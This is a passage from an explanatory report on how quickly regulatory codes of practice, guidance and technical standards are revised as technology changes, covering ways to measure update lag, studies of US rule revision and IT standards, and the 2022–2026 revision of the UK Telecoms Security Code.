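# How Fast Regulatory Codes of Practice Are Revised as Technology Changes

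## What codes of practice are and why they fall behind technology

A code of practice sets out steps that a company or other regulated body can take to meet a broader legal duty. Governments use codes in fields as different as workplace safety, data protection and online services. The legislature passes a law that states the duty in general terms, and a regulator or a group of experts then writes the code, which contains the detail. A firm can usually either follow the code or show that it meets the duty in another way.

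The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* works this way. Parliament placed duties on search engines and on services that carry users' posts, including duties about illegal content and children's safety. It left the practical measures to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which must write codes recommending measures for each duty. Section 49 provides a safe harbour by treating a provider that takes the recommended measures as having complied with the duty. A provider may depart from the code, but it must then have particular regard to users' freedom of expression and privacy, and Ofcom must consider how far the alternative measures extend across the service.

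A safe harbour makes an out-of-date code a more serious problem. Until Ofcom changes the code, a provider that takes an obsolete measure set out in it still complies, because the legal test is the text of the code, not the current state of the technology.

### Four kinds of instrument

"Code" is a loose word, and several other documents do similar work. They differ in legal force and in who can change them.

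A statutory code with a safe harbour, such as Ofcom's, is the kind of code closest to legislation. Statute requires the regulator to write it and sets the legal benefit of following it. Ofcom must also go through a minister and Parliament to change its code.

Following a voluntary code brings a weaker reward. A developer of AI models can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI code), which independent experts drafted under the EU's AI Act of 2024, and cite it as evidence of compliance. Developers that don't sign have to show compliance by other means. Revising such a code requires another round of drafting and, in practice, the continued consent of the firms that signed.

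A guidance document is a regulator's published statement of how it reads the law or means to apply it. It is not formally binding, and the regulator can generally replace it on its own authority. *Strategic or Sincere?* (Raso, 2010), a study of guidance in the United States, describes a typical case. The federal mine safety agency had a binding rule that mine owners must report "diagnosed" cases of lung disease. Owners understood the word in widely different ways, so the agency published an interpretation that a diagnosis existed once a miner's X-ray crossed a particular disease level. A court accepted this as a clarification of the existing rule, so the agency had not needed to consult the public first. Raso remarks that the opposite ruling could have been equally convincing, since the X-ray threshold arguably imposed a stricter requirement.

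Engineers and company representatives write technical standards in non-governmental bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and the standards gain legal effect when a public authority cites them. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, for example, if a manufacturer follows the cited European version of ISO 14971, on risk management, its device is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. To update the legal position, the standards organisation has to agree a new edition, and the European Commission then has to publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

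### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Legislatures move detail out of statutes partly because statutes are slow to change. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls this difficulty the pacing problem. He defined it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a situation in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) distinguished two consequences. Some problems fall under increasingly obsolete legal frameworks, which is the consequence that mainly concerns codes, and others have no meaningful oversight at all.

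The US Clean Air Act shows how a legislature can write a law that is bound to become outdated. In 1990 Congress set graduated requirements for areas with too much ozone and tied them to the air-quality limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. The same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the graduated requirements no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed. The Delaney Clause, a food safety provision from 1958, lasted even longer. It barred any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, at a time when scientists thought carcinogens were rare. Later work suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts held that only Congress could change the wording, and Congress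 did not act until 1996.

Both statutes fixed in law what scientists knew at the time. Andrew Askland sees the same problem in information technology. In his introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), he writes that privacy regulations often address "a snapshot of a technology" that is already moving away from the concepts in the regulations.

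Faster lawmaking would solve only part of the problem, because a legislature can also act too early. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that society can still control a technology while it is young but does not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the motor car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed the car's design and use, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time these effects were obvious, decades later, change had become difficult.

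Controlling a technology late is hard for two reasons. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Groups with an interest in keeping the technology have also formed by then, a political obstacle that *Social Control of Technological Risks* stresses in a more recent restatement of the dilemma.

Collingridge proposed a response to the dilemma, although Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work. He argued that because prediction fails, people should favour decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply and undone at little cost. He also recommended keeping several technical options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. He was writing about technologies, but the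 idea also applies to regulation. If a regulator can easily amend a code, a government can act on limited knowledge and correct mistakes later.

Croy raises an objection that also applies to codes of practice. Correctability costs money, and in the early days of a technology nobody can say how much to spend on it, because that would require the foresight that Collingridge rules out. Before a regulator knows what will need redrafting, it has to pay for staff to watch the technology and staff to redraft the text. Croy concludes that some prediction is usually possible and should guide how much to spend on correctability.

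### Precise rules and open standards

How quickly a legal text goes out of date depends a good deal on how much it settles in advance. Legal scholars discuss this as a choice between rules and standards. A "standard" here is an open-worded test, such as a duty to take reasonable care, rather than a technical standard like those ISO publishes. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the difference as one of timing, in which lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or other adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, uses water pollution as an example. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard might forbid releasing hazardous substances and leave a court to decide which substances count.

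If chemists then discover a new poison, the list doesn't cover it until somebody adds it. The open wording covers it at once, but a factory owner may not have known beforehand whether it would cover a particular chemical.

Each choice imposes costs on different people. A rule is expensive to write, because it requires studying the substances and setting thresholds, but it is cheap to follow and enforce. Kaplow therefore expects rules to work best where the same conduct recurs often. For example, thousands of dry cleaners cannot each commission a study of their solvents, so it makes sense to tell them in advance how to dispose of the fluid. For a chemical that hardly anyone uses, the study may cost more than it saves. Rapid technical change weakens the case for rules because each revision adds to the expense, though a rule that will need replacing can still give useful guidance in the meantime.

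In a regime of duties and codes, the statutory duty is an open standard and the code under it is usually much closer to a rule, even without the word "must". Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by how much people can know in advance, whatever the wording. If everyone expects a court to rely on a certain government study, the position is almost the same as if a rule had incorporated the study. A firm that expects its regulator to judge it by the code is in that position. The duty can therefore remain current for decades while the code goes out of date within a few years, unless the code's drafters also used open wording, for instance by requiring the best methods available at the time.

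Scholars disagree about whether to rely on specific rules or general law when technology changes quickly. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues for relying mainly on general law, such as the law of fraud and negligence, which courts can apply to new facts. In his view, technology-specific rules are especially hard to keep current because American rulemaking has ossified. Agencies must carry out so many analyses, and prepare for so many possible lawsuits, that they put off revising rules or avoid making them. Kaplow, by contrast, observes in his entry that heavily rule-governed fields such as tax and environmental regulation do not change slowly compared with the law of negligence. A rule-maker can commission a study and announce the result, whereas a court has to wait for a suitable case.

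One of Dickinson's own examples gives Kaplow some support. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 made it an offence to exceed "authorized access" to certain computers, and an amendment in 1996 extended it to practically any machine connected to the internet. Courts then disagreed about whether an employee who broke an office computer policy had committed a crime. The Supreme Court settled the question only in 2021, when it adopted a narrow reading by six votes to three. Dickinson rightly presents this as a failure of technology-specific legislation, but the law was also loosely worded and went decades without an authoritative interpretation.

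### The promise of quick amendment

Codes appear to avoid the main drawbacks of both general duties and detailed rules. The duty stays general and rarely needs revision, while the code gives firms the certainty of a rule and the regulator can amend it without waiting for a new statute. The arrangement depends on prompt amendments. If regulators take nearly as long to revise codes as legislatures take to revise statutes, firms receive detailed instructions that suit an earlier technology, and a safe harbour protects firms that follow them.

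There is good reason to expect the least formal instruments to be revised quickly. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (Parrillo, 2019) explains that US agencies can issue and change guidance much faster than binding regulations. An agency normally has to publish a proposed regulation, take public comments and follow other procedures, but the law exempts guidance from these requirements. Agencies use this freedom heavily, and estimates put the page count of an agency's guidance at twenty, forty or even two hundred times that of its regulations.

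The excuse, however, depends on the assumption that guidance binds nobody. Parrillo interviewed 135 people in government, industry and non-governmental organisations, across eight regulatory fields, and found that firms often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance. Most of this pressure comes from the structure of the regulatory scheme. A firm that needs an agency's approval in advance, or that deals with the same officials year after year, has strong reasons not to test whether the guidance is optional. Officials stick to the text because industry and campaigners want consistent treatment, and because judging each departure on its merits takes time and senior attention. Parrillo found these incentives to be weak in some areas, including the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection work. Interviews are better for explaining how the pressure arises than for measuring how common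 it is.

Firms want a say in a text they cannot realistically ignore, and courts and governments have reasons to give them one. Raso cites a 1999 case about the US workplace safety agency, which had promised fewer and lighter inspections to employers who met certain conditions. The programme was voluntary, but the court held that its benefits were so great that employers effectively had no choice. In 2007 the Bush administration went further and subjected guidance to a standardised review, because it was concerned that agencies were using guidance to avoid the rulemaking process. Raso tested that concern with data from the review and found little sign of widespread abuse. This is reassuring about accountability but less so about speed, because if agencies already send their important decisions through the full rulemaking process, they mostly use guidance, the quicker option, for smaller ones.

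The legislature can set the procedure for revising a statutory code from the start, and has reason to, since the code helps decide whether a firm has broken the law. The *Online Safety Act 2023* requires Ofcom, before it makes any substantial amendment, to consult the Secretary of State, representatives of providers, users, children and victims of harm, several public commissioners, and experts in subjects from human rights to emerging technology. The draft then goes to the Secretary of State, who can direct changes on certain grounds, including national security. Next it is laid before Parliament for 40 days, not counting longer recesses, and either House can reject it. If neither does, Ofcom issues the amendment, which comes into force 21 days later. These two periods add about two months after consultation and drafting. Ofcom can skip the consultation and the parliamentary stage if the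 amendment is minor and the Secretary of State agrees, but a new measure against a new kind of harm would be hard to describe as minor.

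## How update lag is measured, and what earlier studies found

The statute fixes the 40 days in Parliament and the 21 days before an Ofcom amendment takes effect, so these periods are easy to measure. Most of the delay between a change in technology and a new code has no fixed length, and some of it is not publicly recorded. Anyone comparing regulators therefore has to decide which period to measure.

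### Interval, lag and process time

The revision interval is the time between one version of a document and the next substantive version. It is the easiest measure to collect because it requires only the two versions' dates. It shows how often a document is revised, but not how soon a revision follows the event that made it necessary.

Update lag is the time from a relevant change in technology until a revised code that addresses it takes effect. The regulator has to notice the change, decide to act, draft a revision and consult on it. A minister, legislature or board may then have to approve the draft before it can take effect. Process time is the part of the lag after the regulator decides to revise the code.

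Suppose a code on fraud prevention dates from January 2022, and a company releases a cheap voice-cloning tool in January 2024. The regulator notices in July 2024 that criminals are using the tool, and in January 2025 it decides to revise the code. Drafting and consultation last until January 2026, approval takes until April, and the new code takes effect in May 2026. The update lag is 28 months, the process time is 16 months and the revision interval is 52 months. If the regulator published only its process time, it would leave out the year between the tool's release and the decision to revise the code.

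The end date can be uncertain too. The US Food and Drug Administration usually publishes guidance as a draft before the final version, and a firm that expects the two to match may follow the draft at once. Parrillo found that firms often feel bound by guidance they could legally ignore, which suggests that some will follow the draft. For those firms, measuring the lag to the date of the final version overstates it.

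### Dating the change in technology

A technology rarely changes on a single day, so an analyst could start counting the lag from the first demonstration of an invention, its public release, its widespread use or the first documented harm. In the fraud example, counting from July 2024, when the regulator saw the harm, shortens the lag from 28 months to 22.

The best date from which to measure lag depends on the question. The date a technology was released to the public is suitable for testing whether a code kept up with it, and outsiders can usually verify that date. The date of the first documented harm is fairer to the regulator, which may have had no good reason to act earlier, as Collingridge's dilemma implies.

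Sometimes none of these dates is clear. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2017), a study of how US agencies revise their rules, describes a restriction that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) imposed in 1970 on the big television networks' ownership of syndicated shows. The case for it weakened as cable and satellite television grew and new networks appeared. The FCC adopted a compromise in 1991, a court overturned it in 1992, and in 1993 the FCC removed nearly all of the restriction. Because the changes in the industry had no single starting date, an analyst could measure the lag from the first cable channels, from the point at which most homes had cable, or from the launch of a new network, and each choice would give a different result.

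Another approach is to measure the flow of inventions. In *Essential Patents and Standard Dynamics*, a study of information technology standards, Baron, Blind and Pohlmann count the patents filed each year in each standard's technical field. They add up the filings since the last release and reduce the running total by 15% a year, so that older inventions count for less. With 100 filings a year, the total would be 100 after one year, 185 after two and about 257 after three. The total returns to zero when a new release comes out.

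This method avoids arguments about which inventions mattered, but it assumes that every new release is fully up to date. A release that left out a major development would still reset the measured lag to zero.

### Telling substantive revisions from corrections

A substantive revision changes what the regulator expects of regulated bodies. Regulators' labels are a poor guide to which revisions are substantive. Wagner and colleagues found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, had issued a "correction" that changed "of" to "or" in a table heading. Another correction changed "should" to "shall" in a rule on lift-slab construction, in which builders raise concrete floors into place, and apparently turned a recommendation into a legal requirement.

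A revision can also change firms' obligations without bringing the text up to date. OSHA postponed part of its formaldehyde standard eight times in three years while it worked through a disagreement with White House officials about paperwork. Simply counting revisions would give a total of eight, although each only moved a deadline.

Leaving out every revision that looks minor can understate how much a rule has changed. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) changed its rule on testing fluoroalkenes, a family of chemicals, five times in six years without inviting public comment. Each change seemed small, but Wagner and colleagues judged their combined effect significant.

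A better test is whether the new text requires a firm that complied with the old one to do anything differently, or allows something the old one ruled out. Comparing the oldest text with the newest will catch gradual changes. To measure update lag, the analyst also has to check that the revision deals with the technological change in question. A code on fraud might gain a long chapter on record-keeping but still not cover cloned voices.

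### The lag under a fixed review cycle

Some codes must be reviewed at fixed intervals. In a simple model of the resulting lag, a review starts every *T* months, and the new text takes effect *P* months after the review starts. A technological change that occurs after a review has started must wait for the next one.

If changes are equally likely to arrive at any point in the cycle, the wait for the next review can be anything from zero to *T* months, and on average it is *T*/2. Every change then takes another *P* months to reach the text in force. This gives:

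mean lag = *T*/2 + *P*

maximum lag = *T* + *P*

If a regulator starts a review every 24 months and takes 12 months to complete it, a change that arrives just before a review starts has a lag of 12 months, while one that arrives just after has a lag of almost 36. The mean lag is 24 months. The regulator can therefore keep its promise of a review every two years and still take almost three years to deal with some changes.

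Cutting a month from the process time reduces the mean lag by a month, twice as much as cutting a month from the cycle. In this example, halving either one brings the mean down to 18 months, but the worst case falls to 24 months with a 12-month cycle and only to 30 months with a 6-month process. The shorter cycle also costs more, because the regulator must do twice as many reviews.

The model assumes that drafters stop considering new developments on the day a review starts. If they continue to consider them for the first four months, the mean and maximum lag both fall by four months. The model also assumes that the next review will deal with the change. If each review has only an even chance of doing so, a change waits one extra cycle on average, which doubles the mean lag from 24 months to 48. Any time the regulator takes to notice the change adds to these figures.

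Where a code has no fixed cycle, its average revision interval can understate the wait between a technological change and the next version. Suppose revisions come alternately one year and five years apart. The average interval is three years, and if every interval were that long, the average wait would be a year and a half. But five-sixths of the time falls within the five-year gaps, so a technological change is five times as likely to arrive in a long gap as in a short one. The average wait is two and a half years in a long gap and half a year in a short one, or about 2.2 years overall.

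The mean lag also determines how far behind a code is. If two relevant changes occur each year and each takes two years to reach the code, an average of four are waiting to be added at any time. If a technology's capability grows exponentially, dividing the lag by the doubling time gives the number of doublings during the lag.

### Counting the documents that nobody has revised

Averaging only the completed intervals between revisions makes regulators look faster than they are, because it leaves out documents they have not yet revised. In a hypothetical set of six guidance documents, regulators revised three after one, two and three years, and the other three remain unrevised after six, eight and ten years. The completed intervals average two years, but half of the documents have already lasted at least three times as long.

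Statisticians call the unrevised documents censored observations, because only the minimum length of each interval is known. Leaving them out removes the slowest cases from the sample. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, includes them. At each age when a revision occurs, the analyst calculates what share of the documents still unrevised and under observation passed that age without a revision. Multiplying these shares together gives a survival curve, the estimated share of documents still unrevised at each age.

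| Age in years | Unrevised documents under observation | Revisions at this age | Share getting past this age | Estimated share still unrevised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 67% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 50% |

No revisions occur after the third year, so the curve stays at 50% until year ten. Because the documents aged six and eight have not been revised, they drop out of the calculation at those ages without lowering the curve.

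The area under the curve gives the mean time that a document remains unrevised. All the documents remain unrevised through the first year, so that year contributes 1. The second year contributes 5/6, the third 4/6, and the remaining seven one half each, or 3.5 together. The sum is six years, three times the average of the completed intervals.

Even six years is a low estimate, because it counts any document that lasts more than ten years as if it lasted exactly ten. A simpler method, averaging the ages of all six documents, gives five years, which is too low because it treats the unrevised documents as if they were revised on the day of data collection. Dividing the 30 years of combined observation by the three revisions gives ten years per revision, but this assumes that the chance of revision is the same every year, and in this example all the revisions came early.

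The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that documents that drop out of view were as likely to be revised as those that remain. This is reasonable if they drop out only because data collection stopped. The assumption fails if a regulator withdrew some of them for being obsolete, or if the oldest documents come from a period when the regulator worked at a different pace.

### How often US agencies revise their rules

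Wagner and colleagues tested an assumption American lawyers have often made, that a regulation hardly changes once an agency has adopted it. They traced 183 original, or "parent", rules through later issues of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The rules came from four programmes: the EPA's limits on toxic air pollutants, its chemical testing requirements, OSHA's safety standards and the FCC's broadcasting rules. They defined a revision as any later final rule that modified, added to or removed part of a parent rule.

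The agencies had revised 73% of the parent rules at least once, and the study reports 462 revisions in all. Its counts for the separate programmes add up to 573, so the total is best treated as approximate. The EPA had revised all 21 of its chemical testing rules and 67 of its 81 air pollution rules, while OSHA and the FCC had each revised just over half of theirs. The OSHA and FCC shares may understate how much those agencies revise their rules, because nearly half of their parent rules were revisions of earlier ones.

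Many of the revisions were minor. Corrections were the second-largest category, and about three-quarters of the revisions to chemical testing rules gave companies more time to comply. Only a third of all revisions went through notice and comment, the full consultation procedure for regulations. For most of the rest, agencies relied on an exception that applies when consultation is unnecessary or against the public interest. In Britain, Ofcom has a roughly equivalent power to skip consultation for minor amendments. In both countries, the quick route is least secure for the most important changes.

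The study shows that agencies change their rules often, but not that they change them in time. It counts revisions from the mid-1970s onward and does not report the intervals between them, so a rule revised once in 25 years counts towards the 73% in the same way as one revised within six months. The study also leaves out guidance.

Its findings on what prompts revisions are more relevant to update lag. More than 99% of the revisions appear to have been made outside any formal review ordered by Congress or the president. In most cases the agency mentioned no formal outside request. The next most common triggers were pressure from interest groups and formal petitions, with regulated companies prominent among those asking. Courts prompted relatively few revisions, but they played a part in four of the six OSHA and FCC cases that the researchers studied in depth.

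An agency that relies on complaints will notice some changes much sooner than others. Companies have a strong reason to complain when new technology makes a rule needlessly expensive for them, but when it makes a rule too weak, the people at risk may not know the rule exists. Wagner and colleagues therefore urge agencies to look for outdated rules where the beneficiaries are poorly represented. A safe harbour probably makes the imbalance worse, because a company that can satisfy the law with an obsolete measure gains nothing by drawing attention to it.

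There is little evidence of this kind. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, welcomed the study because there was "little empirical insight into how agencies review regulations today".

### Promised reviews and actual ones

Reviewing rules on a regular cycle should correct for uneven complaints, because it happens whether or not anyone asks for it, but agencies do not always carry out the reviews they have promised. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched for US programmes that keep existing rules in line with new knowledge. Presidents from Carter to Clinton had told agencies to re-examine their old rules, but only one of these efforts, a 90-day review under George H. W. Bush in 1992, left a public account of its results.

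The researchers listed 32 initiatives. Eleven came from a published summary of the 1992 review, which covered nearly 40 agencies, twelve came from asking lawyers, officials and others, and the remaining nine were government-wide measures. The researchers then checked whether each initiative had taken place and had involved substantive changes to rules, and more than half failed. Six of those that failed were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that agencies had kept any of them.

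Several other initiatives either changed rules or collected evidence about them, but not both. Some agencies changed or abolished rules without collecting new evidence about their effects. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration produced a series of studies on how well its past safety rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used a study to adjust a rule.

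Only five programmes both gathered new knowledge and revised rules in response, which McCray and colleagues call planned adaptation. The programmes cover air quality, aviation safety, the monitoring of medicines after approval, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

Air quality is the most developed of the five. The Clean Air Act requires a review every five years, in which EPA scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, an outside committee checks the summary, and policy officials consider whether to recommend a new limit. Even so, the agency has repeatedly missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed.

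The reviews led the EPA to adjust its standard for airborne particles three times between 1980 and the time of the study. The agency first targeted visible smoke, then particles smaller than 10 micrometres, and later those smaller than 2.5, as research linked the finer particles to more serious harm. McCray and colleagues suggest that reviews more than five years apart might be adequate, given the pace of the science.

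Missed reviews lengthen the lag by a predictable amount. If the regulator in the earlier example skips every other review, its actual cycle is 48 months, even though the code specifies a shorter one. The mean lag rises from 24 months to 36, and the maximum from 36 to 60.

A lack of steady funding can also delay revisions. Expert panels used to revise the recommended daily amounts of vitamins and other nutrients about every five years, with core funding from the National Institutes of Health. That funding ended in 1995, and each review since then has had to wait for a new group of sponsors. Nine government agencies paid for the review of vitamin D and calcium in 2008.

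The aviation programme has no fixed review schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and recommends changes to the authorities, which have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations across all forms of transport. Changes depend on the time needed to investigate and decide, not on the date of the next review. On average, this is faster than a 24-month review cycle if investigating and deciding take less than 12 months. The approach works well for aircraft because crashes are hard to miss and the board also studies near misses, but many changes in software produce no comparable event.

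McCray and colleagues also argue that scheduled reviews encourage research. If everyone regards a rule as permanent, nobody has much reason to pay for research that might show it to be wrong. When a review date is set, scientists and their funders know when new evidence will count. For airborne particles, Congress increased the research budget, and scientists worked for ten years on questions chosen with the next reviews in mind. A schedule may therefore shorten the time needed to notice a change as well as the time needed to decide.

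Agencies dislike reopening their rules. They told McCray and colleagues that their budgets barely covered writing new ones. They may also find it awkward to enforce a rule they might soon relax, or worry about appearing to give in to pressure. The researchers speculate that companies, too, may prefer a poor but stable rule to one that keeps changing.

Five out of 32 is not a general success rate for reviews, because the search was informal and limited to the United States, and a review that nobody could confirm may still have happened. Still, the result fits well with the findings of Wagner and colleagues. American agencies revise many of their rules, but seldom because a review is due.

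### How long IT standards last

Technical standards offer better data than regulations because standards bodies record when each version begins and ends. The largest available study, by Baron and colleagues, uses PERINORM, a database of standards documents from around the world. They selected IT and telecommunications standards that six international bodies issued between 1988 and 2008, and followed them until 2010. Their main sample contains 3,551 standards in 4,671 versions.

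The study counts an upgrade when a new version supersedes an old one. It counts a replacement when a standards body withdraws a standard without a direct successor, because the researchers reason that a different technology has made it obsolete. During the observation period, the bodies withdrew 1,709 versions and 367 whole standards. About 63% of the versions and 90% of the standards were still in force at the end, so averaging only the completed lifetimes would have given a badly wrong result, and the researchers used Kaplan–Meier curves and related methods instead.

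The sample covers 36,179 years of combined observation, with one version withdrawn for every 21 years that a standard was in force. This crude rate should not be read as a typical lifetime, because it mixes active standards with others that hardly anyone needed to change. It is still surprisingly low for a field with a reputation for moving quickly.

Patent ownership affected how the standards changed. Some standards cannot be followed without using a patented invention. Among these, Baron and colleagues found 22 replacements and 391 upgrades, where they would have expected about 67 and 225 if patents made no difference. Both differences remained after the researchers compared standards with similar characteristics, although the gap in replacements narrowed. Patent owners earn money for as long as the standard survives, so they have reason to pay for improvements and resist replacement. Firms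 that have built their compliance systems around a code may likewise support small amendments more readily than a new approach.

Faster technical progress seems to shorten the life of a standard. Knut Blind reached this conclusion in *Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards*, an exploratory study that also used PERINORM. According to Baron and colleagues, he measured the pace of innovation by the number of IT patents filed in each country and found that national standards lasted less time where that number was higher. Blind also found differences between countries that technology did not explain. He recommended that standards bodies adapt how they maintain standards to each technology and coordinate this work internationally.

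Replacing a standard sooner is not always better. Tineke Egyedi and Petra Heijnen examined the stability of IT standards in a chapter of Egyedi and Blind's *The Dynamics of Standards* (2008), and Baron and colleagues cite earlier work by the pair on the tension between keeping up with technology and giving manufacturers a stable basis for their products. A company that has just redesigned a product to fit a standard, or trained its staff to follow a new code, loses money if the standard or code changes again the next year.

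The dates in such databases need careful reading. Baron and colleagues counted only full versions, leaving out amendments and lists of errors. In 2000, for instance, a new version of the MPEG-2 video standard replaced the one from 1996. It included several amendments and corrections from the years in between, so some of the content had changed before the four-year interval ended. Withdrawal dates can also mislead, because older mobile phone standards stayed in force alongside their successors for years after the technology had moved on.

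A standards committee can also review a text and confirm it unchanged. This produces no new version, so version dates alone don't show whether a text was confirmed or neglected. A long revision interval is therefore a reason to look for an update lag, but does not prove one.

### Measuring codes from their own histories

Rules and technical standards resemble codes of practice, but their revision rates cannot simply be applied to codes. Rules usually go through a more demanding procedure, and standards bodies answer more to their members than to a legislature. An analyst has to estimate a code's lag from its own history, using the dates of each version, the consultation papers and the statements that regulators publish with each new text.

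Missing versions are one source of error, because they make two short intervals between revisions look like one long one. Even for formal US rules, Wagner and colleagues found that neither the official list of amendments nor the government's tracking numbers gave a complete history, so they had to search the Federal Register rule by rule. Guidance on a website is even harder to trace, because a regulator can edit a page without keeping the old text.

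The choice of documents also affects the measured lag. Codes that attract attention from journalists and researchers are easier to find, and they are probably revised more often than obscure ones. If so, a sample of well-known codes makes revision look faster than it is. Such a sample is also small, so one unusually slow or fast document can shift the average considerably.

Public records also begin too late to capture the whole process. A regulator usually announces a consultation or a call for evidence, but rarely discloses when an official first raised the problem or a manager agreed to act. Process time measured from the first public sign of work therefore leaves out the time the regulator had already spent working in private.

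The most serious bias comes from starting with the revisions. An analyst who traces each new version of a code back to the technology that prompted it will find lags only for the changes the regulator addressed. This repeats the error of averaging only the completed intervals. The remedy is to start with a list of technological changes, compiled without consulting the code, and to record a censored lag for each change the code still does not cover.

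## The steps of a revision and the time each takes

The UK government has published enough about the Telecommunications Security Code of Practice to date almost every step of a complete revision. The code tells large and medium-sized telecoms companies how to secure their networks, mainly against cyber-attack. The general duties in the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 and more specific regulations from 2022 rank above it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is responsible for the code and takes technical advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Ofcom monitors how far companies follow the code.

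Following the code does not automatically count as meeting a company's legal duties. Ofcom and the courts must take the code into account, but a company can meet its duties in another way. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to suspect that a company is not following the code, the company must explain why. At the end of September 2025, Ofcom was supervising 38 companies against 258 measures.

The first version of the Telecoms Security Code of Practice, issued in December 2022, said that the government would update the code periodically as threats and technologies changed, but set no interval. The trade body techUK, in *Consultation now open on updating the Telecoms Security Code of Practice* (2025), described the code as designed to be a "live" document.

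### From the first issue to the second

DSIT's *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026) gives the issue dates of both versions, 1 December 2022 and 14 July 2026. The revision interval was therefore 1,321 days, or about 43 months.

| Step | Dates | Days | Share of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in use, evidence gathering and drafting | 1 December 2022 to 28 August 2025 | 1,001 | 76% |
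| Public consultation | 28 August to 22 October 2025 | 55 | 4% |
| Cost survey, analysis and redrafting | 22 October 2025 to 3 June 2026 | 224 | 17% |
| Parliamentary scrutiny and issue | 3 June to 14 July 2026 | 41 | 3% |

The longest step includes a period when nobody could have learned much from the code in practice. The code's first measures were not due until 31 March 2024, and Ofcom finished recruiting the staff to supervise it only early that year. Ofcom's first report to ministers, sent on 22 November 2024, covered the two years to October 2024, as the law required. In it, Ofcom (2025) found no new threats or technologies that would warrant an update "at this time". The government repeated this finding when it published the report on 23 January 2025.

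Seven months later the government was consulting on a revised text. DSIT's *Proposals to update the Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2022* (2025) cited security advice from the NCSC and feedback from Ofcom and industry. It also said Ofcom's report had helped identify where the code needed changes, although the report's published version, which is redacted, recommended none.

The department did not say when the NCSC gave its advice or when officials decided to act on it, so the process time can only be estimated. The code was issued 320 days, or ten and a half months, after the consultation began. If officials decided to revise the code after the January statement, the process took between ten and a half and about 18 months. It may have taken longer, because Ofcom and the NCSC were already keeping a joint list of possible changes in 2024.

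The consultation received 30 responses. Companies then asked for a better chance to explain what the changes would cost, so the department ran a separate nine-week survey, from 25 November 2025 to 28 January 2026, which received seven replies. Eighteen weeks later, on 3 June, the minister, Narayan (2026), announced that the department was laying the revised draft before Parliament.

Revising the code took longer than creating it, at least in the public stages. DCMS (2022), the department then responsible, opened a consultation on the original code and the regulations on 1 March 2022, and the government issued the code 275 days later. However, the government could build the original on guidance that NCSC experts had already drafted.

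### What the law fixes

Section 105F of the Communications Act 2003 sets the procedure for issuing codes of practice about security measures. The Secretary of State must publish a draft and consult Ofcom, the companies it would cover and anyone else the minister considers appropriate. The minister then lays the draft before Parliament, where either House can reject it within 40 days. If neither does, the minister may issue the code, which comes into force on publication unless it specifies another date.

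The 40-day period is the only part of this procedure with a fixed length. It ended on 12 July 2026, and DSIT issued the code two days later. The count excludes any time when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued, or when both Houses are adjourned for more than four days, so a draft laid shortly before a recess waits longer. The first code was published 87 days after it was laid before Parliament, counting from 5 September 2022, the laying date given in Ofcom's slides *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* (McQuaid, 2022).

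The law requires consultation but does not say how long it must last. It also sets no deadline for starting a revision, analysing responses or redrafting. About 97% of the revision interval therefore depended on how much evidence officials wanted, how many of them were available and what else they had to do.

Ofcom's guidance on telecoms security shows how much a regulator's priorities can affect the time a revision takes. Ofcom published two documents in December 2022, one on keeping networks running and one on how it would supervise companies. It can replace either on its own authority, and Parliament had no part in either timetable. Ofcom replaced the first after 21 months, following a consultation. In 2024 it said it expected to consult on the second in 2025, and a year later it postponed the consultation to 2026. *Proposals to update our General Statement of Policy under section 105Y*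 appeared after more than three years of experience with the regime.

### What the revision changed

The change log in DSIT's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026) shows the old and new wording side by side. It omits corrections to grammar and formatting, and the replacement of "telecoms providers" with "public telecoms providers" throughout. The listed changes are mostly clarifications and new material, but an entry can contain more than one kind of change.

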